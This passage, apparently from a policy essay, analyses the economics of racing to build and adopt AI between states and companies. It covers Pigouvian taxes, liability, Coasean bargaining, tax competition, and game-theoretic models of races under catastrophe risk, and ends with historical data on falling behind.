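Each unit of one state's speed lowers the other's payoff by 6, of which 4 is lost standing and 2 is accident harm. If each state took account only of the accident harm it causes its rival, both would slow to 6 and get a payoff of −6. If each took account only of the lost standing, both would slow to 4 and get 0. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar split for three AI companies racing to build more capable models. In that illustrative calculation, the contest for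 position accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it carries a 25% chance.

The calculation can also include benefits that spill over to the rival. If each unit of speed also gave the rival a benefit of 1 through copied techniques and lessons, the net harm would be 5 and the best joint speed would be 3. If the benefit were 6, it would cancel the harm, and the speed of 8 that each state would choose on its own would also be the best joint speed.

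These numbers are illustrative, not drawn from data about any country. They were chosen to produce a dilemma, and some other numbers would not. The result also depends on the form of the payoff. Here a greater danger slows the race, but not by enough. If d doubles to 4, each state acting alone slows from 8 to 6, while the best joint speed drops to zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that hurts every player equally, whoever causes it. The harm then cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, so a bigger disaster deters nobody.

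### The textbook remedies

Pigou's best-known remedy is a tax equal to the harm the polluter does to others. In the example, the tax is b + d = 6 for each unit of speed. Not counting the rising cost of hurrying, an extra unit of speed is worth 8 to a state without the tax and 2 with it, so each state chooses h = 2 without being ordered to. Each pays 12 in tax. If the collector returns the money in equal sums that do not depend on speed, each state ends up with 2. If the collector destroyed the money, each would end up with −10, which is still better than the −16 it gets without the tax.

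The tax has to roughly equal the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a lower tax leaves part of the harm unpriced. A charge of 4, for instance, would leave both states at a speed of 4.

Taxing a factory's pollution requires an authority that can measure the smoke, price the damage and force the owner to pay. No authority has that power over states. If a government taxes its own army for using AI, it only moves money from one ministry to another, and the country still gains by adopting AI faster.

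Governments also correct externalities from their own country's point of view. Pigou mentions that Germany protected its farmers partly because farming supposedly produced men fit for military training. He treats this as an unpaid benefit that a state might subsidise, though Germany's neighbours would presumably have seen it as a harm.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a tax meant to work without a world government. AI companies would join voluntarily because a regulator would arrange profitable deals for them to share computing power and data. The regulator would charge a fee on each deal, equal to the expected harm from speeding up AI development, and spend the money on AI safety research. It would exclude companies that made deals without telling it. The threat of exclusion deters companies that want more deals, but it would do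 less to deter the American and Chinese armed forces, which have few joint projects to lose.

Liability makes whoever causes an accident pay the victims afterwards. Nobody has to price the harm in advance, but a court has to establish who caused it, and the party at fault has to be able to pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) recommends liability for companies that deploy AI agents whose work nobody has checked. Such a company keeps the gains while everyone else bears the risk, and liability for rare disasters would shift that risk back to the company.

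States have occasionally accepted liability to one another. When fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged land in Washington State, the two governments agreed to arbitration. The tribunal made Canada pay and, in 1941, ordered controls on the smelter. Both governments had consented and the source of the fumes was obvious, but these conditions are less likely to hold for military AI. States are generally immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do. Victims of a stolen cyberweapon would also have to show how much of their loss was the fault of the government that built it rather than of the thieves.

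Liability would also do little about lost standing. Courts make careless drivers pay for crashes, but they do not normally make a good shop compensate a worse one for taking its customers. If each state in the example had to compensate the other for accidents and nothing else, both would slow only to 6.

A regulator can impose a limit, such as h = 2, instead of using prices. It needs a rough idea of the right limit and the power to punish those who exceed it. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, calls government "in a sense, a super-firm", because it can decide how people use their property without buying their agreement. No body has that kind of power over the United States and China. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, but both countries have a veto there.

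Each state can regulate itself, but then the regulator is also in the race. The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements, belongs to the department that is trying to adopt AI faster. Later in *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou warns that public authorities are prone to ignorance, pressure from interest groups and corruption, so a market failure provides only an initial case for intervening.

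In a related objection, the economists Kashdan and Klein argue that Frank's plan to tax positional spending wrongly assumes that government activity is much less positional than the activities he wants to tax. The objection is stronger here because military competition is about as positional as anything a government does.

A state that limits only itself is also left worse off. If A alone slows from 8 to 2, the two states' combined payoff rises from −32 to −14, but A's own payoff falls from −16 to −34. Domestic rules benefit A only to the extent that they stop its officials from neglecting harm to A.

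Ronald Coase argued that taxes, liability and zoning often lead to bad results because economists had misunderstood the problem. Stopping a factory from harming its neighbours harms the factory, so someone has to compare the two harms. In his best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd raises the damage from $3 to $6 a year. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give up the steer, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If bargaining costs nothing, the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

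The two states could make a similar bargain without money, each slowing down in exchange for the other doing the same. When a state slows from 8 to 7, it loses 0.5 and its rival gains 6. Its loss grows with each further step, but is still only 5.5 for the step from 3 to 2. On the next step it would lose 6.5, more than its rival would gain, so the bargaining stops at h = 2. This is the same speed that Pigou's tax produces, reached without a tax.

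Helbling says such a bargain needs clear property rights, low transaction costs and no important facts known to only one side. Coase includes in those costs the inspection needed to make sure the other side keeps its word. A farmer and a rancher know who owns the land, can see the cattle and can sue over a broken contract. No state owns a right to its place in a ranking of military powers, and each would have to inspect the other's software. Once they had agreed on a speed of 2, either could gain 18 by secretly going back to 8. No court will enforce the bargain, but states that expect to deal with each other for years may have reason to keep it anyway.

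If bargaining costs too much, the parties can merge. Coase observed that someone who owns several neighbouring properties takes their effects on one another into account without needing contracts. In the example, a single government over both states would choose h = 2, because it would gain nothing from one state overtaking the other and would suffer all the accidents. A merger requires owners who are willing to sell or a buyer who can force them to. Companies merge routinely, with courts to enforce the terms, but states rarely merge by consent, and the United States and China are not going to.

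Allies get some of the benefits of a merger without becoming one country. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, because it does not much fear an American lead. Sharing knowledge can also reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, AI companies that published every finding at once would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. An army could hardly publish how its targeting works, but it could share some accident reports, which might reduce the harm to both sides without revealing much else.

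### Competition in taxes and rules

Governments compete in similar ways when no weapons are involved. In tax competition, a country cuts its tax on company profits to attract investment from its neighbours. It has no reason to count the revenue its neighbours lose, and they may cut their own rates in response. If all cut by the same amount, none gains investment at another's expense and all have less money for public services. The comparison with AI is not exact, because lower taxes may also increase total investment and some people welcome any pressure that stops governments from taxing too much.

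More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. The agreement can work without a world tax office because, if one country taxes a company's profits at less than 15%, others can collect the difference. A country therefore gains little by undercutting the others. But in 2025 the United States persuaded the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to support exempting American companies from the agreement's main rules.

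AI adoption would be harder to fix this way. Armies can waive tests in secret, whereas tax rates are public. A country also cannot run a test that another country's army has skipped, the way it can collect a tax that another country has declined to collect.

In a race to the bottom in regulation, a country loosens its rules to keep companies from leaving or losing business to foreign rivals, and other countries follow. Stafford and colleagues use the phrase for states that rush to deploy a risky technology because a rival may gain by deploying it first. The same can happen among suppliers within one country. A company that insists on limits to how the Pentagon uses its model may lose the contract to one that accepts "any lawful use".

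Standards sometimes rise instead. Carmakers that had to meet California's strict exhaust rules to sell cars there often found it cheaper to build all their cars to those rules. This happened because California could keep dirty cars out of a large market, and no country has similar control over what a rival's army buys. An army might still copy a rival's tests if they made weapons more reliable.

States can also compete by holding each other back. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes governments that restrict exports of advanced chips, exclude foreign firms from subsidies or shape regulations to suit local companies. The economist Joan Robinson used "beggar thy neighbour" in the 1930s for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. Aaronson suggests that American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital may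 fit that description.

Such policies are tempting because, in the worked example, a state gains 6 for each unit by which it slows its rival, from better standing and fewer accidents, without giving up any of its own speed. Aaronson warns that these policies could reduce trust among nations, and a bargain over speed would depend on that trust.

### If the rival is aggressive

The worked example treats lost standing as a harm whichever state suffers it. A critic can object that the world may benefit when an aggressive rival loses standing.

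Pigou made a similar argument about business. Some writers thought that a company with a better machine should count the losses of competitors whose old machines fell in value. Pigou called this a fallacy, because whatever the old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. A town that kept out electric lighting to protect its gasworks would only hurt itself. Similarly, if a state would use a military lead to invade its neighbours, those neighbours gain when it falls behind.

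Suppose that A is peaceful, B is aggressive, and we give no weight to B's standing. A's speed then does harm only through accidents, so the right charge on A falls from 6 to 2, and A should choose a speed of 6. If each unit of A's lead also gave other countries 2 in extra security, the right charge would be zero, and A would be right to choose 8. So the objection can justify A's haste if the value of a lead outweighs the harm from accidents.

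This objection is a good argument against A slowing down alone, because B would then pull ahead, but a much weaker one against both slowing down together. A has no lead whether both are at 8 or both are at 2, so an aggressive B is no better placed against A at the lower speed, and the accident harm is a quarter as large. The objection counts against mutual restraint only if A would pull ahead in an open race, and Scharre thought it unclear which country had the advantage.

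A rule that only aggressive states must slow down is also hard to apply. Inside a country, a court decides who the aggressor was, but states judge this for themselves. An American official who expects China to attack Taiwan will want China to fall behind, while a Chinese official who regards the United States as the aggressor will want the opposite. Each will exempt their own country from the rule.

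A state could try to make its lead less frightening instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might credibly commit to restraint, for instance by writing principles about sovereignty into the specifications its AI systems are meant to follow. It suggests that other countries with powerful AI might usefully do the same. If each state made commitments that the other believed, a lead would benefit the leader less and harm the laggard less. With b at 1 instead of 4, each state in the example would choose a speed of 5 without a tax or treaty. But developers cannot yet reliably make AI systems follow their specifications, and governments still lack good ways to check each other's claims about them.

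## When racing is the rational choice

In the worked example, each state did better at the higher speed whatever its rival did. With other payoffs, a state might want to race only if it expected its rival to race, or it might not want to race at all. Several researchers have built models to find out which quantities determine whether racing is rational. Most of these models are about building very powerful AI, so their results need adjusting before they apply to armies and ministries that use AI.

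### The trust game

In the earlier example, two armies can each field a new targeting system now or test it for a year first. One army's payoffs are as follows, and its rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival tests first | Rival fields it now |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 3 | 0 |
| Field it now | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If fielding the system while the rival is still testing has a payoff of 4, the army should field it now whatever the rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff is only 2, perhaps because an untested system causes more trouble than a year's lead is worth, the army does best by doing whatever its rival does. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, one in which both armies test and one in which neither does. Both armies prefer the first, but an army that expects its rival to rush should rush too. With these payoffs, testing is the better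 choice if the army thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at nearly every intellectual task, would be a trust game. They start from the usual case for racing, that the first state to build it could overpower any other. A technology that strong could also overpower the state that built it, if the state lost control. Rivals might go to war to stop the project, and whoever controlled the system could use it against their own country's institutions. A government that believes the case for racing should therefore want nobody to race.

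They add that a side can rationally hold back without being certain that its rival will too. The worse a mutual race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back. If testing together were worth 10 in the table instead of 3, an army should test whenever it thought the chance of its rival testing was more than one in nine.

But Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government that fears superintelligence builds it anyway. American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a system they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider a Chinese system as bad as losing control of their own, so they go ahead. If they put the chance of China building one at 5%, they would hold back.

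In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the leader gained dominance. Mutual restraint is also worth 3, so they conclude racing is no longer the dominant choice.

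That is true only in the strict sense of "dominant". With those values, racing is worth as much as restraint if the rival holds back and more if the rival races, so a government loses nothing by racing. It has a positive reason to hold back only if racing alone is worth less than 3. The two philosophers warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but this point depends on their order.

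The argument about expectations is stronger. A government that races makes its rival more likely to race, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. In a trust game, this could start a race that neither side wanted, though it would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would race anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint meant to beat China could cause China to start racing.

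### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which self-interest alone can lead teams to take either full precautions or none. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

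A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, the team does not care who wins.

Take n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, a little, it wins more often, which is worth s × e/μ for each unit cut. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs 1/n. The two balance when

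s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears, although neither team has become any kinder to the rest of the world.

Information changes the result. For two teams with μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

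| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on low safety. When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous one. When enmity is low, as in the second row, it can be safer for all capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own.

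More teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In the model, the teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. Enmity cannot exceed 1, so no team prefers a disaster to losing. Under these assumptions, a government that could lower enmity or the payoff from cutting corners would change how much racing is rational.

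### A state that is behind

Stafford and colleagues model the decision to deploy a risky technology, which is closer to adoption than a contest to invent one. Two states learn about the technology over time, through three levels of knowledge. In each period, each state either waits or deploys any version up to its current level. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. A version one level below the state's current level is safer, and at the third level disasters stop. A disaster gives both states −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where enmity, e, is again below 1.

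A state that waits may reach the safe version of the technology, but its rival may win first. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with what it has, it deploys at once. Catching up makes such a laggard less dangerous, because it can then deploy something equally capable that it understands better. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. The opposite is true for Armstrong's teams when they all know one another's capabilities.

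In this model, making a technology safer can also make the race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most capable version they can if its chance of causing disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard may hold back, and above 20% the leader may too. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could lead both states to deploy a technology they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it reduces the danger substantially.

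The example is a best case because the model often has several equilibria, and the calculations use the one with the lowest risk of disaster. In a middle range, each state avoids the riskier versions only if it expects the other to avoid them. The states then face the trust game again, even though the model began with different assumptions.

States' uncertainty about the gap between them matters as well as its size. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for performance as they race to field a dangerous new military technology. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Learning about a rival, for example through spying, can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that find they are far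 apart compete less, while states that find they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety.

A leader may also be able to give a laggard a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact doesn't need a court to enforce it, but whether it can work depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader.

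### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be far worse than losing. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities decide the result:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
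- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about whether capability will actually decide who wins

If the race ends safely, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. If the winner was racing, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both states are harmed. Racing improves a state's chances of winning against a rival that has paused.

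Whether a state pauses depends on the harm it expects from losing control of AI and on what its rival does. There is one threshold of harm above which it will pause if its rival pauses, and another above which it will pause even if its rival races. Depending on where the two states stand relative to these thresholds, there are four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In two of them, both states pause or both race. The third is a trust game, in which either of those could happen. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it expects to win safely, while the laggard races because it sees cutting corners as its only chance.

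Their formulas give the following ranges for the cost of losing control, if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale):

| Capability gap | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

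When two states think losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, they are in a trust game if they are equal, but both pause if one has a lead of 0.2. If they think losing control would be only twice as bad, the same lead turns the trust game into a chase, with a cautious leader and a reckless laggard.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can sustain a pause once the cost exceeds 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because a state that sprints is less sure of gaining anything. A smaller danger makes restraint harder. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of the 15% that Roussel and colleagues use, the cost would have to exceed 2.9 before equal states could sustain a pause. They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary a great deal.

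"Pause" is a slightly misleading term, because in the formulas one state still wins, safely, when both pause. That is closer to careful development than to the ban on superintelligence that the paper discusses, under which nobody would get the prize.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful. They point to open letters by researchers, polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This evidence concerns only one of their four quantities. Governments may also have come to think that winning matters more. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which describes a winner's advantage of 1. If governments see both more harm in losing control and more benefit in winning, restraint need not get any easier.

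### Keeping pace with safety

In the models so far, the race ends when somebody wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race with no finish line, in which each side can change its speed at any time and respond to what the other has done. The players are two companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, and they ask whether such companies could slow down voluntarily. They mention only in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

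Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold also rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and institutions. No disaster can happen while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. The danger, or hazard, may grow with the distance above the threshold, and it lasts as long as the leader remains above the threshold, even if the leader has stopped moving.

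A company's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. As an illustration, suppose α is 10% and β is 6% per unit of capability, a company at full speed gains one unit a year, and g is 0.5.

If both companies race, each one's profits grow by about 4% a year, which is α − β. If both move at half speed, along the threshold, profits grow by about 2% and there is no danger. Racing together therefore gains them two percentage points of growth a year. It is worth it only if the chance of disaster is below 2% a year. In general, joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds

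(1 − g)(α − β)

If the hazard varies with distance, the comparison uses what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to each company as it is under the varying hazard.

A second cutoff applies when a company's rival never slows down. Suppose the company has a small lead, so its own speed determines how far the frontier goes beyond the threshold. If it drops to half speed for a while, it avoids the danger during that time but gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α, or 5% a year. It gets none of that growth back, because its rival does not slow in return. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5%.

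| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not racing whatever the rival does |

Between the cutoffs, the companies are in a trust game. Both would rather pace than race, and each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other starts racing. But if each expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing down first.

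In this example, a hazard of 2% a year adds up to about an 18% chance of disaster in ten years, and 5% a year adds up to about 39%. Companies can rationally race at odds that most people would find appalling, partly because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies counted any of the harm to society. A government would presumably count some of that harm, at least to its own citizens.

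The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much each side suffers from the other's progress. If β rises to 9% and α stays at 10%, the lower cutoff falls to 0.5% a year while the upper one stays at 5%. Rivals who gain almost nothing from advancing together have the most to gain from mutual restraint, but they still have no reason to slow down alone. This fairly describes two armies whose strength matters mainly relative to each other, and suggests that the trust game is more common between armies than between companies.

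Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.75, they fall to 1% and 2.5%. A higher threshold makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth that pacing sacrifices, and the second effect influences the companies' incentives more. Safety research can backfire in Stafford's model, but it helps here because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can advance in step with safety and collect the benefits without taking any risk. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance past the threshold, because the worst dangers of a race then come late.

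Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If the leader is only a little above the threshold, it may wait for safety and its rival to catch up. If it is far above, waiting would mean years of lost growth with the danger still present, so it keeps racing. A rule that companies could have followed from the beginning may no longer be in their interest after they have broken it for long enough.

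### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

A company may be able to race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. A longer delay makes the lead bigger and the threat of retaliation weaker.

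Assuming again a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 8% a year, their formula gives the longest delay in seeing a rival's work at which joint pacing survives. If the hazard is 2.1% a year, just above the lower cutoff, each company has to see its rival's work within about seven months. At 3%, a delay of about six years is tolerable. At 5% or more, pacing survives any delay, because a secret race is too dangerous even for a company whose rival never finds out. Below 2%, pacing fails even with complete openness.

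Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals is dangerous, but they study a different kind of knowledge. Their teams learn how strong the others are and then choose their level of safety once, so they can use the information only to judge whether a gamble is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether the other has kept to the pace, in time to respond. A government might reasonably want its rival to see that it has delayed a weapon but not how good the weapon is. Showing one without the other is difficult, which is a problem for anyone who has to verify an agreement.

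Secrecy is probably a bigger problem for armies than for companies. A company has to release a product to make money from it, which shows competitors what the product can do, but an army can use a planning system for years without showing anyone. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments may also disagree about which is ahead, because software is hard to observe. In a trust game, each government then has to rely on guesses, and a wrong guess is enough to start a race.

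### From building AI to adopting it

The strongest reasons for racing to build superintelligence are weaker for racing to adopt AI, partly because a single winner is unlikely. An army that adopts translation software six months before its rival has an advantage only for that period. Katzke and Futerman argue that when AI spreads gradually, as machinery did in the Industrial Revolution, other states can keep up through their own development and adoption, so being first brings no decisive military advantage.

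Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a winner's advantage of 0.1 would make two equal states with low uncertainty and the same 15% risk both pause, even if a disaster were no worse than losing the prize. The real advantage from adopting AI early may well be larger than that, and it surely varies from use to use. Unlike software that drafts memos, a system that finds an enemy's submarines might win a war, so the old reasons for racing apply to it.

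When adopted AI fails, it also tends to harm the adopter first. If a targeting system mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, the army that fielded it loses the vehicles. Even a selfish government therefore has a reason to avoid such failures, whatever its rival does. When Stafford and colleagues extend their model to include these private risks, their main results hold, except that a state no longer rushes in order to stop its rival from causing a shared disaster. Both states can still take risks that leave them worse off, because each wants the reward for winning. Stafford and colleagues mention that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the armed forces rapidly changed their aircraft. The American government kept making these changes even though it bore the losses itself.

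So private harm makes racing less attractive without ruling it out. It also makes mutual restraint less attractive, because each state has less to fear from its rival's use of AI. An army may be happy to see its rival deploy unreliable software, and would then have no reason to give up anything to prevent it.

Adoption is also easier to reverse than invention. A ministry can switch off a chatbot or take a drone back for more tests. This reduces the loss from misplaced trust, since an army that has held back can start again when it sees its rival moving. In the trust game between the two armies, an army that tests while its rival fields its system gets 0. If it can catch up quickly and get 0.8 instead, it needs to be only about 17% sure that its rival will test, rather than 50%, for testing to be the better choice.

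Not everything can be reversed, though. Staff who have worked with a system for years may no longer remember how to work without it, and nobody can call back a missile after launch. A state also can't catch up quickly unless it notices in time that its rival has adopted AI. If the rival does so secretly and war comes suddenly, the army that waited may not learn that waiting was a mistake until the first day of fighting.

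Governments adopt AI one system at a time, so they can move quickly on one and cautiously on another. None of these models includes that option. Two states could rush to automate paperwork, where their rivalry hardly matters, and still hold back on systems that advise commanders whether to strike first. Anyone who claims that a state "must race" on AI as a whole is treating these cases as one game, even though their dangers and prizes differ.

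Lastly, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the players can't affect how fast the safety threshold moves. But a government that adopts AI has some control over this, because its testing offices, training and experience determine how much capability it can use safely. If it cuts its testing staff to go faster and g drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the cutoffs in the example rise from 2% and 5% to 3% and 7.5%. Restraint is then worthwhile only when the danger is greater, so racing may become the rational choice partly because of the government's own cuts.

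### Whether a state acts as one player

In all of these models, a state is a single player that knows its own interests and acts on them. Roussel and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. A national decision results from many smaller contests, which they call nested games. An American president's party, for instance, also wants to win the next election, so it may prefer a quick success to a policy that would serve the country better over 20 years.

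The Pentagon shows how far an official's incentives can differ from the state's. Because Hegseth's memorandum rewards usage, a commander who adopts a weak tool gets credit this year, while soldiers or the commander's successor may suffer the consequences if it fails. If each official faces incentives like these, the department can race even when the country would gain by testing. Telling the president that the country is in a trust game would not change the commander's incentives.

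Internal divisions also slow states down. Congress has not granted the money for the drone build-up, and new chatbots took almost nine months to join the Pentagon's portal. Even when a leader decides to race, the bureaucracy may not follow. Divided governments may race more than united ones where officials get the benefits and others bear the burdens, but less where several offices have to agree.

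The case for restraint, like the case for racing, assumes rational players. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments will understand this, since policymakers with no experience of such a system may dismiss it as science fiction. They think this complacency makes a preventive war less likely, but it could also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control. Governments should be less likely to misjudge the AI they already use, because its failures are visible, at least to the people who work with it.

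In a trust game, each side also has to predict what the other will do, and a divided state is hard to predict. Chinese analysts can read Hegseth's statement that "speed wins", but they can see much less of the delays in his department. American analysts can read both Xi's instruction to proceed gradually and procurement notices with short deadlines. If each side plans around the more alarming evidence, each may race against a rival that is slower than it thinks.

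## What a state loses by falling behind

Roussel and colleagues use one number in their formulas, the winner's advantage, to represent everything that the loser of a race gives up. Officials who warn about falling behind have several losses in mind. A government can fall behind a rival's armed forces or economy, criminals and spies who use AI, or the companies it is supposed to regulate. A three-month lag might be serious in one of these cases and trivial in another.

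### A rival's armed forces

An army that discovers it needs a technology may not have time to adopt it. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steckler (2026) argues that what American forces have already built, tested and trained with will matter far more than what they can improvise under fire. Hundreds of Americans died in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan because mine-resistant vehicles arrived several years late. In Ukraine, senior leaders at first dismissed cheap, video-piloted drones as too low-tech, and Russia gained an early advantage.

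Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints, an army without it has to launch five times as many drones to get the same number through. Even with it, the strikes are not very precise, and every drone needs at least one pilot.

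An army that falls behind in AI guidance can afford to catch up, since one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are spreading too easily to give the United States a lasting lead like the one it had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. If he is right, the United States will lose part of its old advantage even if it adopts AI as fast as any other state.

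Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, proposed "adoption-capacity theory" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why armies that can buy the same technology get such different results from it. He argues that the speed of adoption depends on how much money a technology requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Expensive technologies that fit existing habits favour rich, established powers, while cheap ones that need a new kind of organisation can favour newcomers, which have fewer careers and routines to protect.

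Steckler served in an American helicopter squadron that had the money for drones but had not reorganised to use them. In Iraq in 2006, the Army sent out drones and Apache helicopters as teams, and a commander there said this raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with an older drone, the Shadow, and treated it as an extra pair of eyes for the helicopter pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle, so units started leaving it behind when they went to war. The Army still named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

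Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes a similar lag during the Cold War. Early laser-guided bombs worked, but the American military was slow to use them widely because tests took a long time, the services quarrelled and doctrine changed slowly. Chatbots and small drones cost little by military standards, so if Horowitz is right, the gap between armies will depend mainly on how well each one reorganises.

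### A rival's economy

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The law professors Arbel and Tokson quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) as an example of the thinking they oppose.

There is some historical support for Schumer's view. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch published estimates of manufacturing output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100.

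| | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 100 |
| United States | 9 | 21 | 69 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 52 |
| France | 9 | 20 | 39 |
| China | 6 | 4 | 3 |

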